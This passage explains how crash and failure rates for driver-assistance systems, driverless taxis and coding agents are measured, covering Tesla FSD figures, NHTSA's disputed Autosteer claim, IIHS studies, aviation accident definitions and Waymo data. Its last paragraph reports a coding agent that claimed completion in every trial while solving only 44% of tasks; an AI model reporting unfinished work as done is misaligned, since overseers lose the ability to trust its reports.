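Goodall's adjustment for age matters when comparing Teslas with the general public. In a 2018 survey, 47.5% of Tesla owners were between 55 and 74, compared with 27% of licensed US drivers, and few were under 25, the age group that crashes most. The adjustment raised Tesla's crash rates by about 11%. It would change the ratio between FSD and manual driving only if the two groups of Tesla drivers differed in age, which the survey does not show.

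FSD's crash rate depends partly on the person supervising it, as with the supervised test cars in San Francisco. Tesla lists the driver's ability to take over among the reasons for its low collision rates. If FSD became reliable enough that drivers stopped watching closely, the crash rate could rise even as the software improved.

### Crashes that send no data

Tesla learns of most crashes from data the car transmits, which requires a mobile signal and an antenna that survives the impact. In its investigation of Autopilot, NHTSA found crashes with the system engaged that Tesla had not learned of from transmitted data. Koopman says he knows of several fatal crashes in which Tesla reported receiving no data because the damage was so severe.

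Missing crashes change the rate ratio only if the share missing differs between FSD and manual driving. If half of each were missing, both crash rates would be too low, but the ratio would still be correct. Missing data alone could explain the 0.55 ratio only if at least 45% of FSD crashes were missing, and the share would have to be higher if any manual crashes were missing too.

However, NHTSA found that Autopilot crashes into vehicles and obstacles ahead were often severe because neither the system nor the driver reacted, so the car hit them at high speed. If FSD crashes follow that pattern, they may destroy the antenna more often than manual crashes do, but there is no evidence that the difference is anywhere near large enough to produce the whole result. Tesla spent several months checking its data with the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, including whether each collision was in the right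 group. The check used the cars' telemetry to confirm collisions, and telemetry alone cannot reveal a crash that sent none.

Lost data matters more when Tesla compares itself with the US average, because police can record a crash even if it destroys the car's antenna. It also matters for minor crashes. NHTSA says Tesla largely received data only when an airbag or similar device deployed, and airbags deploy in 18% of the crashes that police report. The dashboard includes minor collisions, defined by a sudden change in speed, but many scrapes would fall below that threshold.

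### Which cars to compare with

Changing the comparison group affects the result more than the illustrative change of window does. On highways, FSD's ratio is 0.55 against Teslas with active safety features but 0.18 against Teslas without them. The second group is mainly early Model S and Model X cars. Tesla considers them the best stand-in for the average vehicle on the road, which is more than 12 years old. But an owner deciding whether to turn on FSD has a car with the safety features either way, so the 0.18 includes benefits that do not depend on FSD.

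Tesla's comparison with all US vehicles also uses different crash definitions for the two groups. Tesla says on its public safety page that it estimates the national rate from police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed away, while its own major collisions are those in which a restraint deployed. A car can need towing without its airbags going off, so the national figure includes crashes that Tesla would leave out of its own major collisions. When Koopman compared FSD with Teslas that have active safety features instead of the US average, FSD's claimed advantage fell from about 5.9 times to 1.8 times. That is close to the dashboard's highway ratio of 0.55, which also means about 1.8 times as many miles per crash.

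Tesla regards the comparison within its own fleet as the most direct and statistically valid one. It is clearly better than the national comparison, but Tesla has changed the comparison groups in ways that are hard to follow. In January 2023, it revised its past Autopilot reports and merged manual driving with and without active safety features into one group. In the second quarter of 2020, there were 44.1 crashes per 100 million manual miles with those features and 64.1 without them, and the merged group had 61.3. Goodall calculated in his note on the revision that, if the merged rate is a simple average over all manual miles, about 86% of those miles would have to be without active safety features. That is surprising, because Tesla's automatic emergency braking turns on by default at the start of every drive.

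Tesla also revised Autopilot's rate for that quarter from 22.1 to 19.7. Before the revision, the ratio between Autopilot and manual driving with active safety features was 0.50. Afterwards, the only ratio a reader could calculate was 0.32. Tesla said it had removed duplicate records and events in which no restraint deployed, but Goodall found no explanation that fit the new manual rates.

The FSD dashboard also compares separate groups, but one of its studies uses a better comparison. For lane changes between 6 October and 26 November 2025, Tesla looked only at Hardware 4 cars whose owners had enabled FSD, and compared lane changes under FSD with manual ones in the same group of cars. This removes differences between old and new cars, and between owners who want FSD and those who don't. On highways, there were 8 minor collisions in 163 million lane changes with FSD and 528 in 106 million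 manual ones, so the collision rate with FSD was about 1% of the manual rate.

That ratio is far lower than the 0.48 for all minor highway collisions. Part of the difference may arise because drivers sometimes take over at dangerous moments, such as to squeeze into a gap or avoid a stopped car, and then change lanes manually. Tesla states its five-second rule for the fleet collision study, not for this one, so it is unclear how Tesla would classify a lane change that began just after a hand-over. A study of major collisions that compared the same cars and owners, and counted collisions separately for each few-second interval after FSD stops, would be a much stronger test than either study.

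## The 40 percent claim for Tesla's Autosteer: miles left out of the count

Comparing the same cars with and without a feature removes many differences between drivers, but only if all the miles on both sides are counted. In January 2017, NHTSA published such a comparison for Autosteer, the part of Tesla's Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane. The rate of crashes in which an airbag deployed, it reported, had fallen by almost 40% after Autosteer was installed. The figure appeared in the report that closed NHTSA's investigation of a fatal Florida crash in which a Model S on Autopilot drove under a tractor-trailer.

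NHTSA did not publish the crash counts or the mileage. Quality Control Systems Corp.'s *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) takes both from the agency's own spreadsheet, which covers 43,781 cars. There were 86 deployments in 64.8 million miles before installation and 192 in 235.9 million miles afterwards:

before: 86 ÷ 64.8 = 1.33 per million miles

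after: 192 ÷ 235.9 = 0.81 per million miles

The ratio is 0.61, a fall of 39%. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.48 to 0.79, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

A footnote in NHTSA's report explained that the count after installation included every mile, whether or not Autosteer was on. Tesla still cited the 40 percent figure as evidence for Autopilot in March 2018, after a driver using the system died in California. According to Insurance Journal (2018), NHTSA responded that it had made only a "cursory comparison" and had not assessed how well Autosteer worked or whether drivers had it on. The agency had wanted to know whether cars with Autosteer crashed more often, which could have been a reason to investigate further.

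A 39% fall is also implausibly large for a feature that drivers use only some of the time. If Autosteer makes no difference when it is off, it can remove 39% of all crashes only if at least 39% would otherwise have happened while it was on. If the share were exactly 39%, it would have to prevent every one of them. Drivers use such systems mostly on motorways, and Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, notes that interstates carried 26% of US miles in 2021 but had 10% of the crashes. Airbag crashes in Teslas may be distributed differently, but something other than Autosteer probably produced much of the fall.

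### Where the missing miles went

Quality Control Systems, a data analysis company in Maryland, asked NHTSA for the data in February 2017 and sued four months later. NHTSA refused, arguing that disclosure was likely to cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". It released the data in November 2018, after the court ruled against it.

According to the data, NHTSA had asked Tesla for each car's mileage when Autosteer was installed, but Tesla supplied the last odometer reading before installation and the first one after. If the two readings matched, the installation mileage was apparently exact. For most cars, the readings differed or at least one was missing.

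| Odometer readings around installation | Cars | Deployments / million miles before | Deployments / million miles after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same reading before and after | 5,714 | 32 / 42.0 | 64 / 52.8 |
| Different readings, with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 / 22.7 | 45 / 63.2 |
| Reading after installation only | 14,260 | 15 / 0 | 46 / 78.4 |
| Neither reading, treated as having Autosteer from new | 14,791 | 3 / 0 | 32 / 41.5 |
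| Other incomplete records | 135 | 0 / 0.1 | 5 / −0.1 |
| All cars | 43,781 | 86 / 64.8 | 192 / 235.9 |

For eleven cars with no final odometer reading, NHTSA's spreadsheet subtracted the reading after installation from zero, which produced negative mileage. The amount is too small to matter, but the two zeros in the "before" column matter a great deal, because NHTSA counted 18 airbag deployments before installation in cars for which it counted no earlier miles. Three of those deployments were in cars that NHTSA assumed had had Autosteer from new, so that assumption can't have been right for every car.

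The cars with a gap between readings have a less obvious problem. Suppose a Tesla got Autosteer at 7,000 miles. Its last odometer reading before that was 2,500 miles, its next was 9,000, and its final one was 16,000. NHTSA's method counts 2,500 miles before installation and 7,000 after it, and drops the 6,500 in between. It would still count a crash at 5,000 miles, even though the crash happened during the dropped miles.

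Now suppose there are a thousand such cars, Autosteer makes no difference, and there is one crash per million miles throughout. There will be 7 crashes before installation and 9 after it. NHTSA's method gives 7/2.5, or 2.8 per million miles, before installation and 9/7, or 1.29, after it. The useless feature appears to cut crashes by 54%. In general:

apparent ratio = true ratio × (1 + dropped miles after ÷ counted miles after) ÷ (1 + dropped miles before ÷ counted miles before)

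Dropping the same number of miles from the before and after totals therefore still favours the feature if fewer miles were counted before installation than after. In the earlier drug example, researchers deleted waiting time in which no event could have happened. Here the deleted miles included crashes, and those crashes stayed in the count.

The invented car is close to the average for the 8,881 real ones, whose gaps total about 58 million miles, or 2.6 times the mileage NHTSA counted for them before installation. Quality Control Systems Corp. found that most of the gap came from cars with very few counted miles before installation, and concluded that NHTSA had greatly undercounted the earlier driving. The pattern shows how little of that driving was recorded, but not at what point in each gap Autosteer was installed.

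We can test how much this matters by keeping only the two groups that have miles on both sides. They had 68 deployments in 64.7 million miles before installation and 109 in 116.1 million after it, which gives rates of 1.05 and 0.94. The fall shrinks from 39% to 11%, and the confidence interval for the ratio, about 0.66 to 1.21, now includes no change. Restoring the gap miles then gives almost any answer:

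| Treatment of the 58 million gap miles | Rate before | Rate after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All dropped | 1.05 | 0.94 | 11% fall |
| All counted as after installation | 1.05 | 0.63 | 41% fall |
| Split equally | 0.73 | 0.75 | 4% rise |
| All counted as before installation | 0.55 | 0.94 | 70% rise |

The extreme cases are unrealistic because they put every installation at one end of its gap, but the data don't rule out a moderate fall or rise.

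### The 5,714 cars with exact mileage

In the cars with apparently exact mileage, the airbag deployment rate rose 59% after Autosteer was installed, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. This is the only group with complete mileage before and after installation, so dropped miles can't explain the increase. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates, 1.59, is about 1.04 to 2.43.

Quality Control Systems Corp. also fitted a regression that adjusts for mileage, in which Autosteer multiplied the odds of a deployment by 2.4 (1.57 to 3.8). The 59% increase is more believable. Deployments doubled from 32 to 64, but the cars also drove further after installation, so deployments per mile should have less than doubled. The regression gave a larger increase because, in these data, higher mileage went with fewer deployments. The company suggests that crashed cars spend time off the road for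 repairs, or never return. If so, crashes reduce mileage, and adjusting for mileage distorts the comparison.

These cars may also be a poor guide to the rest of the fleet. They make up 13% of the cars but 65% of the counted miles before installation. After installation, the other three large groups had 123 deployments in 183 million miles, or 0.67 per million miles. That is little more than half the rate of 1.21 for the cars with exact mileage. Dropped miles would tend to make the other groups' rates too high, so they can't explain why those rates are lower. Wrongly treating some cars as having Autosteer from new could explain part of the difference. Hackaday suggests that early adopters may have driven less cautiously or tried the new feature recklessly. Whatever the reason, it would be a mistake to apply the 59% to all 43,781 cars.

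Scrapped cars create another bias, this time against Autosteer. NHTSA asked only about cars that had Autopilot, so the data leave out any car that was written off before it could get the software. The miles before installation are therefore partly immortal time, because a crash that destroyed the car could be counted only if it happened after installation. The 59% increase would disappear if about 37% of the cars that crashed before installation had been scrapped. Quality Control Systems points out that 83 of the 86 cars recorded as crashing before installation were later back on the road, but this is weak evidence of how many were scrapped, since scrapped cars could not be among the 86.

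Other changes to the cars also bias the comparison in Autosteer's favour. According to IIHS's *Reality check* (2018), Tesla switched on forward collision warning in January 2015, automatic emergency braking in March and Autopilot in October. Some of the miles before Autosteer were therefore driven without emergency braking, while the miles after it were driven in cars with both emergency braking and Autosteer. Comparing these cars with the same models without Autopilot over the same months could have helped separate the effects, but NHTSA did not request data on cars without Autopilot.

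The reanalysis shows that the 40% claim was unfounded, but it doesn't show that Autosteer caused crashes. Quality Control Systems says it can't judge how trustworthy the data are, even for the cars with exact mileage. Tesla objected that the analysis covered only about 0.5% of the miles its cars had driven by 2019, according to Insurance Journal (2019). This is a good reason to want newer data, but the objection applies equally to the 40% figure, which came from the same records. In Jalopnik's *Feds' Tesla Autosteer Safety Investigation Was Bullshit*, Quality Control Systems' president, Randy Whitfield, rejects the charge that his company dismissed most of the data, since its report accounts for every car.

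NHTSA said in 2019 that it was reviewing the report "with interest" and would comment as appropriate. Hackaday wrote that the agency had retracted its claim, but neither the agency's 2019 statement nor its 2018 statement did so.

### Insurance claims and crashes by equipped vehicle

Researchers don't need to know when a system was on if they compare cars that have it with cars that don't. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organisation of IIHS, does this with insurance claims. It divides the number of claims by how long the cars were insured, so it doesn't need odometer readings.

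For the Model S, HLDI compared claims before and after Tesla enabled Autopilot. Collision claims, which cover damage to the driver's own car, fell by 13%, but claims for injuries and for damage to other people's property did not change significantly. The 13% is much smaller than NHTSA's 40% for the same feature, but it doesn't directly contradict it, because insurance claims include many minor crashes that don't set off an airbag.

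HLDI's studies of the Nissan Rogue show that an early result may not last. In 2019, HLDI wrote that early evidence indicated ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's Level 2 system, was preventing crashes. By 2021, it found no additional benefit from ProPILOT beyond that of the car's warning and emergency braking systems. Those systems were associated with an 8% reduction in claims for damage to others. HLDI also found no significant additional benefit from BMW's Level 2 system, Driving Assistant Plus.

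Claims data could hide a real benefit, according to IIHS (2024), because they do not record the type of road. Level 2 systems work mainly on fast roads, while many claims come from low-speed bumps. Cicchino, the institute's head of research, therefore looked at police-reported crashes of the same Nissan and BMW models in 17 states. She counted only the types of crash that these systems might prevent, and separated limited-access roads, such as motorways, from roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less.

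| Cars with a Level 2 system against cars with only the related crash-avoidance features | Limited-access roads | Roads up to 35 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan Rogue, running into the vehicle ahead | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
| Nissan Rogue, leaving the lane | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |
| BMW, leaving the lane | 0.89 (0.68–1.17) | No significant difference |

Rogues with ProPILOT had about a quarter fewer of these crashes on limited-access roads, but their advantage was at least as large on slow roads, where drivers rarely use the system and its lane centring works only behind another vehicle. Cicchino concluded that the cars or their owners probably differed in some other way. Better headlights are one possibility, since they were more common on Rogues with ProPILOT and the difference in lane-departure crashes was largest in the dark, when the ratio on limited-access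 roads was 0.57.

The slow-road comparison is a valuable check, but it also lacks some exposure data. Cicchino knew how far the cars drove in total but not on each type of road, so she divided both sets of crashes by the same total miles. If people who buy ProPILOT do more of their driving on motorways, the system will look worse than it should there and better than it should on slow roads. Suppose they did 36% of their miles on motorways and other Rogue drivers did 30%. The ratio of 0.74 would then fall to 0.62 per motorway mile (0.74 × 30/36). Nobody knows whether the two groups differed that much, or at all.

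IIHS's president, David Harkey, compared partial automation to power windows and heated seats. The data do not establish a safety benefit, but they are too imprecise to rule one out. Only 69 of the lane-departure crashes on limited-access roads involved Rogues with ProPILOT, and the BMW interval includes both a 32% reduction and a 17% increase. The cars, from model years 2013 to 2019, also had early versions of these systems.

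More recent studies of this kind give much clearer results for crash-avoidance features, which act only when there is danger. UMTRI (2026), the University of Michigan's transport research institute, matched about 12 million GM vehicles from model years 2020 to 2024 to more than 700,000 police-reported crashes. The reductions in injury crashes ranged from 14% for lane keep assist to 57% for automatic emergency braking, according to CollisionWeek's *GM-UMTRI Study Finds Advanced Driver Assistance Features Cut Injury Crashes* (2026). These figures don't measure the safety of Level 2 driving, although cars with crash-avoidance features often have Level 2 systems too. An earlier study that Cicchino cites found no meaningful difference in crash risk between cars with and without Super Cruise, GM's Level 2 system.

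### Why equipment and use can give different answers

Counting every crash in equipped cars resembles the intention-to-treat analyses of the rofecoxib trials, because the count includes a crash whether it happens two seconds or two minutes after the driver takes over. A crash rate for active use, such as Tesla's for FSD, is closer to an on-treatment analysis.

The effect for all equipped cars is smaller because it includes driving without the system. If r is the rate ratio while the system is on, and p is the share of crashes that would otherwise have happened during that driving, then:

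ratio for equipped cars = 1 − p × (1 − r)

Cicchino cites a field test in which drivers used Volvo's Level 2 system for 8 to 20% of their miles on limited-access roads, depending on the version. In another study, 28% of cars with Super Cruise never used it, and the rest used it for an average of 40% of the miles where it was available, or about 29% overall if both groups drove similar distances. Suppose a system cuts crashes by 45% while it is on, and the miles driven with it would otherwise have had a proportional share of crashes. The ratio for equipped cars would then be 0.96 with 8% use, 0.91 with 20% and 0.87 with 29%. The BMW result of 0.89 is consistent with all three ratios, and also with the system having no effect.

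The dilution is much greater when a study includes all roads and all crashes. Cicchino estimates that 6% of US police-reported crashes in 2021 were of the relevant types and on interstates. Even a system that never failed could therefore prevent only about 3% of all crashes if drivers used it for half of that driving. Detecting a 3% reduction reliably would take about 17,000 crashes in each group.

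Disagreement can also have causes other than dilution. Suppose one group of cars has a system and another doesn't, and each group drives a total of 100 million motorway miles. Half of each group's miles are easy, with 0.2 crashes per million miles, and half are hard, with 1 crash per million. The system has no effect on safety, and drivers use it for 40 million of the easy miles.

| Driving | Crashes / million miles | Rate per million miles |
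|---|---|---|
| Equipped cars, system on | 8 / 40 | 0.20 |
| Equipped cars, system off | 52 / 60 | 0.87 |
| Equipped cars, all miles | 60 / 100 | 0.60 |
| Cars without the system | 60 / 100 | 0.60 |

The crash rate with the system on is 0.23 times the rate with it off, but cars with the system crash exactly as often as cars without it. Both calculations are correct. The rate is lower with the system on because of where drivers chose to use it, and comparing all the driving done by each group of cars removes the effect of that choice.

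Suppose the system also causes 6 extra crashes just after hand-overs. Under a state-at-impact rule, those crashes count as manual driving, and the ratio for active use improves slightly, from 0.23 to 0.21. The equipped cars now have 66 crashes against 60, a ratio of 1.10. Unlike a window of a few seconds, the comparison by equipment would also capture any harm to the driver's attention or skill that lasted into later manual driving.

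However, buyers choose their cars' equipment, and the Rogue's lower crash rate on slow roads suggests how much that choice can matter. Manufacturers also sell features in packages. BMW's emergency braking worked over a wider range of speeds on cars that also had adaptive cruise control, so Cicchino could not isolate the Level 2 system's effect on rear-end crashes and left those crashes out of the BMW analysis. She recommends studies that use data transmitted by the cars to record when and where drivers have the system on. If those studies also included every crash and every mile of the equipped cars, researchers could calculate both kinds of rate from the same driving.

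## Flights and driverless rides: counting the whole trip

Counting every crash in equipped cars takes in a lot of driving with the system switched off. If a system does all the driving, researchers can count whole trips without that problem. Aviation has long counted accidents by the whole flight, even though human pilots and autopilots routinely pass control back and forth.

### From boarding to disembarking

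The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets the international standard for accident investigation in Annex 13 to its founding convention. Under Annex 13, an event on an aircraft with people aboard can count as an accident if it happens between the time someone boards to fly and the time everyone who boarded has left. The US regulation, 49 CFR 830.2 (eCFR, *§ 830.2 Definitions*), covers the same period, from when any person boards "with the intention of flight" until "all such persons have disembarked". To count, the event must be associated with the aircraft's operation and must kill or seriously injure someone or substantially damage the aircraft.

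An accident belongs to the flight whether the pilot or the autopilot was flying, so it still counts if the pilot disconnects the autopilot ten seconds before the aircraft runs off the runway. But if a mechanic is hurt while testing an engine and nobody has boarded to fly, the injury falls outside the definition.

Nobody boards a drone, so the US rule for unmanned aircraft covers the time from when someone activates the system "with the purpose of flight" until it is deactivated at the end of its mission.

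Under the US regulation, an injury is fatal only if the person dies within 30 days of the accident. Suppose a hard landing on 1 March seriously injures a passenger. The accident is fatal if she dies on 29 March but not if she dies on 5 April, though it still counts as an accident because of the serious injury. The 30 days are a follow-up period and don't change which accidents belong to the flight.

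An accident rate based on these definitions measures the safety of flights, not of autopilots, because pilots and autopilots share the flying. In a driverless taxi, the safety of the trip is much closer to the safety of the system.

### Waymo's driverless miles

When a safety driver takes over before a possible crash, researchers have to simulate what the car would have done otherwise. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues note in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (2023) that this adds uncertainty. Waymo, the driverless taxi company, used such simulations in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), which covers more than 6.1 million miles around Phoenix. The data contain only one collision in which a Waymo car rear-ended another vehicle, and it was simulated.

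Driverless trips don't need these simulations. There is no driver to take over, so every mile and every crash counts as the system's. In an early comparison on this basis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023) studied Waymo's first 7.14 million driverless miles, up to October 2023. They reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, against 2.80 for human drivers. The paper's final version raised Waymo's rate to 0.6, still about 79% below the human rate.

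In September 2026, Waymo (2026) published an update based on about 38 times as much driving as that study. Its cars had covered 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. The rates below, from Waymo's safety page, are per million miles.

| Result of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
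| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 0.18 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 0.18 |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo or benchmark vehicle itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | 0.05 |

The two airbag rows cover the same driving, but the ratio is about four times as high when airbags in other vehicles count too. Similarly, Waymo uses the most serious injury to anyone in the crash, because counting only its own passengers would miss people its cars injured who were outside them.

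Waymo produced these figures itself, but IIHS reached a similar conclusion. Its study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than that of human drivers, close to the 82% Waymo reported.

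The results varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a reduction of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate. The institute had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, and it could not calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish their mileage.

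### What belongs to a driverless trip

Waymo leaves out trips with a specialist behind the wheel because, as Kusano and colleagues explain, it is hard to separate what the specialist contributed from what the software did. Both the crashes and the miles from those trips must be left out. Of the 89 Waymo crashes that IIHS judged serious enough to report, 64 happened on driverless trips and 25 on supervised ones. Dividing all 89 by the 50 million driverless miles would give 1.78 crashes per million miles and shrink the reduction from 68% to 56%.

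Waymo's published crash rate includes trips with remote assistance. When a Waymo car meets an unusual situation, it can contact a person who helps it interpret its surroundings. Waymo says this person does not drive the car, and it includes all crashes in driverless operation. The rate therefore measures the software together with the staff who assist it.

Companies describe remote staff differently in federal crash reports. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that Waymo lists its driverless crashes as having no operator, while Cruise, a former competitor, listed a remote one. If "driverless" means having no operator, the reports for 2021 to 2024 contain 456 driverless crashes, all but one Waymo's. Including cars with only a remote operator raises the total to 576. Jang uses both definitions because a remote operator might be driving the car, which would arguably give it a human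 driver.

A Waymo car that stops in the road and gets hit also stays in the count. The company leaves out cars in valid parking spaces, even though their software is running, because police data classify parked vehicles as fixed objects rather than vehicles in the crash. It also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car. If a Waymo car brakes suddenly and two cars behind it swerve into each other, the crash doesn't count, even if someone alleges that the Waymo car contributed. Excluding these crashes matches the human data, but an engineer looking for defects would want to see them.

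Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Aviation's boarding rule would exclude these miles, while a rule like the one for drones would count them, as Waymo does. Counting them makes sense because an empty taxi can still hit a pedestrian.

But an empty car has nobody inside to injure. Among crashes that involved an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, Jang found that someone was hurt in 28% of those with driverless cars and 66% of those with human drivers. For driverless cars carrying passengers, the figure was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen about as much as injury crashes. Empty cars are therefore unlikely to explain most of Waymo's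 advantage.

### Matching crashes and miles

The RAVE checklist, which Scanlon and colleagues drew up with researchers from industry, insurance and universities, makes fifteen recommendations for studies of driverless vehicles. The first is to make the automated and human data compatible for crashes and exposure. Both datasets must use the same definition of a crash, and the miles in each must come from the driving that could have produced its crashes.

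A driverless fleet's record counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so the human figure must also count vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. If researchers compared a fleet's crashed vehicles with the number of human crashes, an exactly average fleet would look nearly 80% worse than human drivers.

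Crash rates can also be wrong because the mileage doesn't match the crashes. The benchmark paper by Scanlon and colleagues describes a 2017 comparison by Teoh and Kidd that counted human crashes on all types of road but took its mileage only from city-maintained roads. Including freeway crashes but not freeway miles made human drivers look worse. The mileage also covered all types of vehicle, while the crashes involved only passenger vehicles. This made human drivers look better, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

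Minor crashes are the hardest to match. For crashes with any property damage in San Francisco, Kusano and colleagues had two human benchmarks, 10.49 per million miles from police data adjusted for unreported crashes and 64.9 from ride-hailing cars fitted with recording equipment. A driverless fleet with 30 such crashes per million miles would look about three times as dangerous as human drivers on the first benchmark and less than half as dangerous on the second. Kusano and colleagues called their results for these crashes inconclusive.

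The figures for injury crashes are less uncertain. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the human benchmark would be about 2.6 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%, so its rate would still be well below the human one.

### Comparing types of crash without mileage

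Jang compared the kinds of crashes that automated and human-driven vehicles have, which didn't require the missing mileage data. The study used the federal crash reports for automated vehicles and a national sample of police-reported crashes for human drivers. A language model sorted the written accounts into crash types. Jang also removed 174 reports in which the system was not engaged at impact. This could exclude crashes in which a supervised car handed control to its driver just before impact, but the main comparison covers cars with no driver aboard.

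Only some of the driverless cars' crashes were serious enough for a person to report, so Jang tried five definitions of a reportable crash. Under all five, single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path each made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes.

Other differences depended on how a reportable crash was defined. When a tow of either vehicle was enough, reversing crashes made up about ten times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones. When only a tow of the other vehicle was enough, no reversing crashes remained. Companies often tow a driverless car because it can't resume driving by itself, even if the damage is slight, so a tow is a poor measure of how serious the crash was.

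For rear-end crashes, Jang used a method called quasi-induced exposure. It assumes that the more a group of cars drives, the more often other drivers run into the back of them, so the number of cars hit from behind can stand in for mileage. The striking ratio is then:

striking ratio = times the group's cars hit the vehicle ahead ÷ times another vehicle hit them from behind

The baseline ratio for human drivers is 1. For driverless cars the ratio was 0.121 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23), or about one strike for every eight times a driverless car was struck. It ranged from 0.077 to 0.150 depending on the definition of a reportable crash, an almost twofold difference, but stayed far below 1. Without the dominant operator, the ratio was 0.143, with a much wider interval of 0.00 to 0.45.

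The language model was unreliable on this point because companies write the accounts. Recorded points of contact showed that the automated car struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model's output matched in only 7 of them. Jang therefore calculated the ratio from the contact points.

A low ratio could also mean that driverless cars brake abruptly and get hit more often. IIHS's mileage data make this less likely for Waymo. Its cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often per mile than human drivers did, and other vehicles hit them from behind 40% less often. If abrupt braking were a serious problem, we would expect Waymo's cars to be hit from behind more often than human drivers. Dividing the two relative rates gives 0.09/0.60, or 0.15, which is close to Jang's result, although both studies used many of the same reports.

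### What a whole-trip rule gains and loses

The main benefit of counting the whole trip is that a crash still counts even if the system hands over control just before it. Nobody has to choose between a five-second and a thirty-second cutoff, or work out from a damaged recorder when the system switched off.

A drawback of counting the whole trip is that it includes crashes the system could do little about. Front-to-rear collisions make up 88 of Waymo's roughly 180 injury crashes, and the company's reduction for them is 48%, compared with 96% for collisions at intersections. IIHS's results suggest that in most front-to-rear collisions, someone else ran into the Waymo car.

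Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes, and in 30 of them another vehicle hits the driver's car while it waits at a red light. A driverless system that prevents 90% of the other 70 but none of those 30 has 37 crashes over the same distance. Its rate ratio is 0.37 overall but 0.10 for the crashes it could influence. A long risk window causes the same kind of dilution in a drug study. The 0.37 is the right figure for a city estimating how many crashes to expect, but an engineer would learn more from the 0.10.

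A whole-trip count is also a poor guide to cause. A crash counts the same whether the taxi ran a red light or was hit by another driver while it waited. Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault, which it considers a legal question. Liability insurance claims are a better guide, since they leave out crashes for which nobody seeks compensation from the other side. Waymo cites a study led by the insurer Swiss Re that covered 25 million driverless miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Compared with drivers of newer cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%. But liability isn't the same as cause, and Waymo collaborated on the research.

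Whole trips must be counted for the comparison group as well. In a hypothetical example, a driverless taxi fleet and a human-driven one are equally safe. Each drives 10 million miles, half of them without passengers, and has 12 crashes with passengers aboard and 8 without. The driverless company counts all its crashes and miles, so its rate is 2.0 crashes per million miles.

| What the human taxi company counts | Crashes / million miles | Human rate | Driverless / human |
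|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes and all miles | 20 / 10 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| Crashes with passengers, but all miles | 12 / 10 | 1.2 | 1.67 |
| Crashes and miles with passengers | 12 / 5 | 2.4 | 0.83 |

In the second row, the driverless fleet looks 67% worse because the human company has left out crashes but kept the miles. In the third row, the human fleet's crashes and miles cover the same driving, but the driverless fleet looks 17% better because the row compares whole shifts with passenger rides.

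Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers in the same areas because there are no public data on crashes and mileage for taxi and ride-hailing drivers alone. The human figures come from police reports and total mileage, which cover whole trips, including those with driver assistance, regardless of whether the driver or the system had control at impact. Comparing Waymo's crash rate with Tesla's rate for FSD, which uses a five-second window before impact, would mean comparing an unsupervised system over a whole trip with a supervised one over part of a trip.

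## Coding agents: faults found after the change is accepted

A code change keeps running after the AI agent that wrote it has finished. A fault can surface at any time until someone replaces the code, so the carry-over period can last for years. If a failure counted only when the agent was active in the five or thirty seconds before the harm, almost none would be counted. Researchers instead start from the change and choose how long to follow it.

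Suppose an agent rewrites the refund calculation for an online shop and runs the tests on 1 June. A developer reviews the change on 2 June and merges it into the shared code. The shop releases the new version on 9 June. On 14 July some customers get the wrong refund, and a developer merges a fix the next day. In December, someone discovers that the June change also exposes customers' addresses.

| Measure | Last day it can count | Record for this change |
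|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | 1 June | Success |
| Change merged | 2 June | Success |
| Revert within 14 days | 16 June | No revert |
| Fix within 30 days | 2 July | No fix |
| Fix within 90 days | 31 August | One fix |
| Production incident | No fixed limit | One incident, if someone traces it to the change |
| Security flaw | No fixed limit | One flaw, if someone finds it |

A revert undoes a change completely. Here the developer repaired the code instead, so a count of reverts would miss the incorrect refunds even with no time limit.

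The agent's own report that it has finished is an even weaker measure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a test on 50 tasks in which one model submitted work in every trial but solved the task in only 44% of them, according to an outside check.

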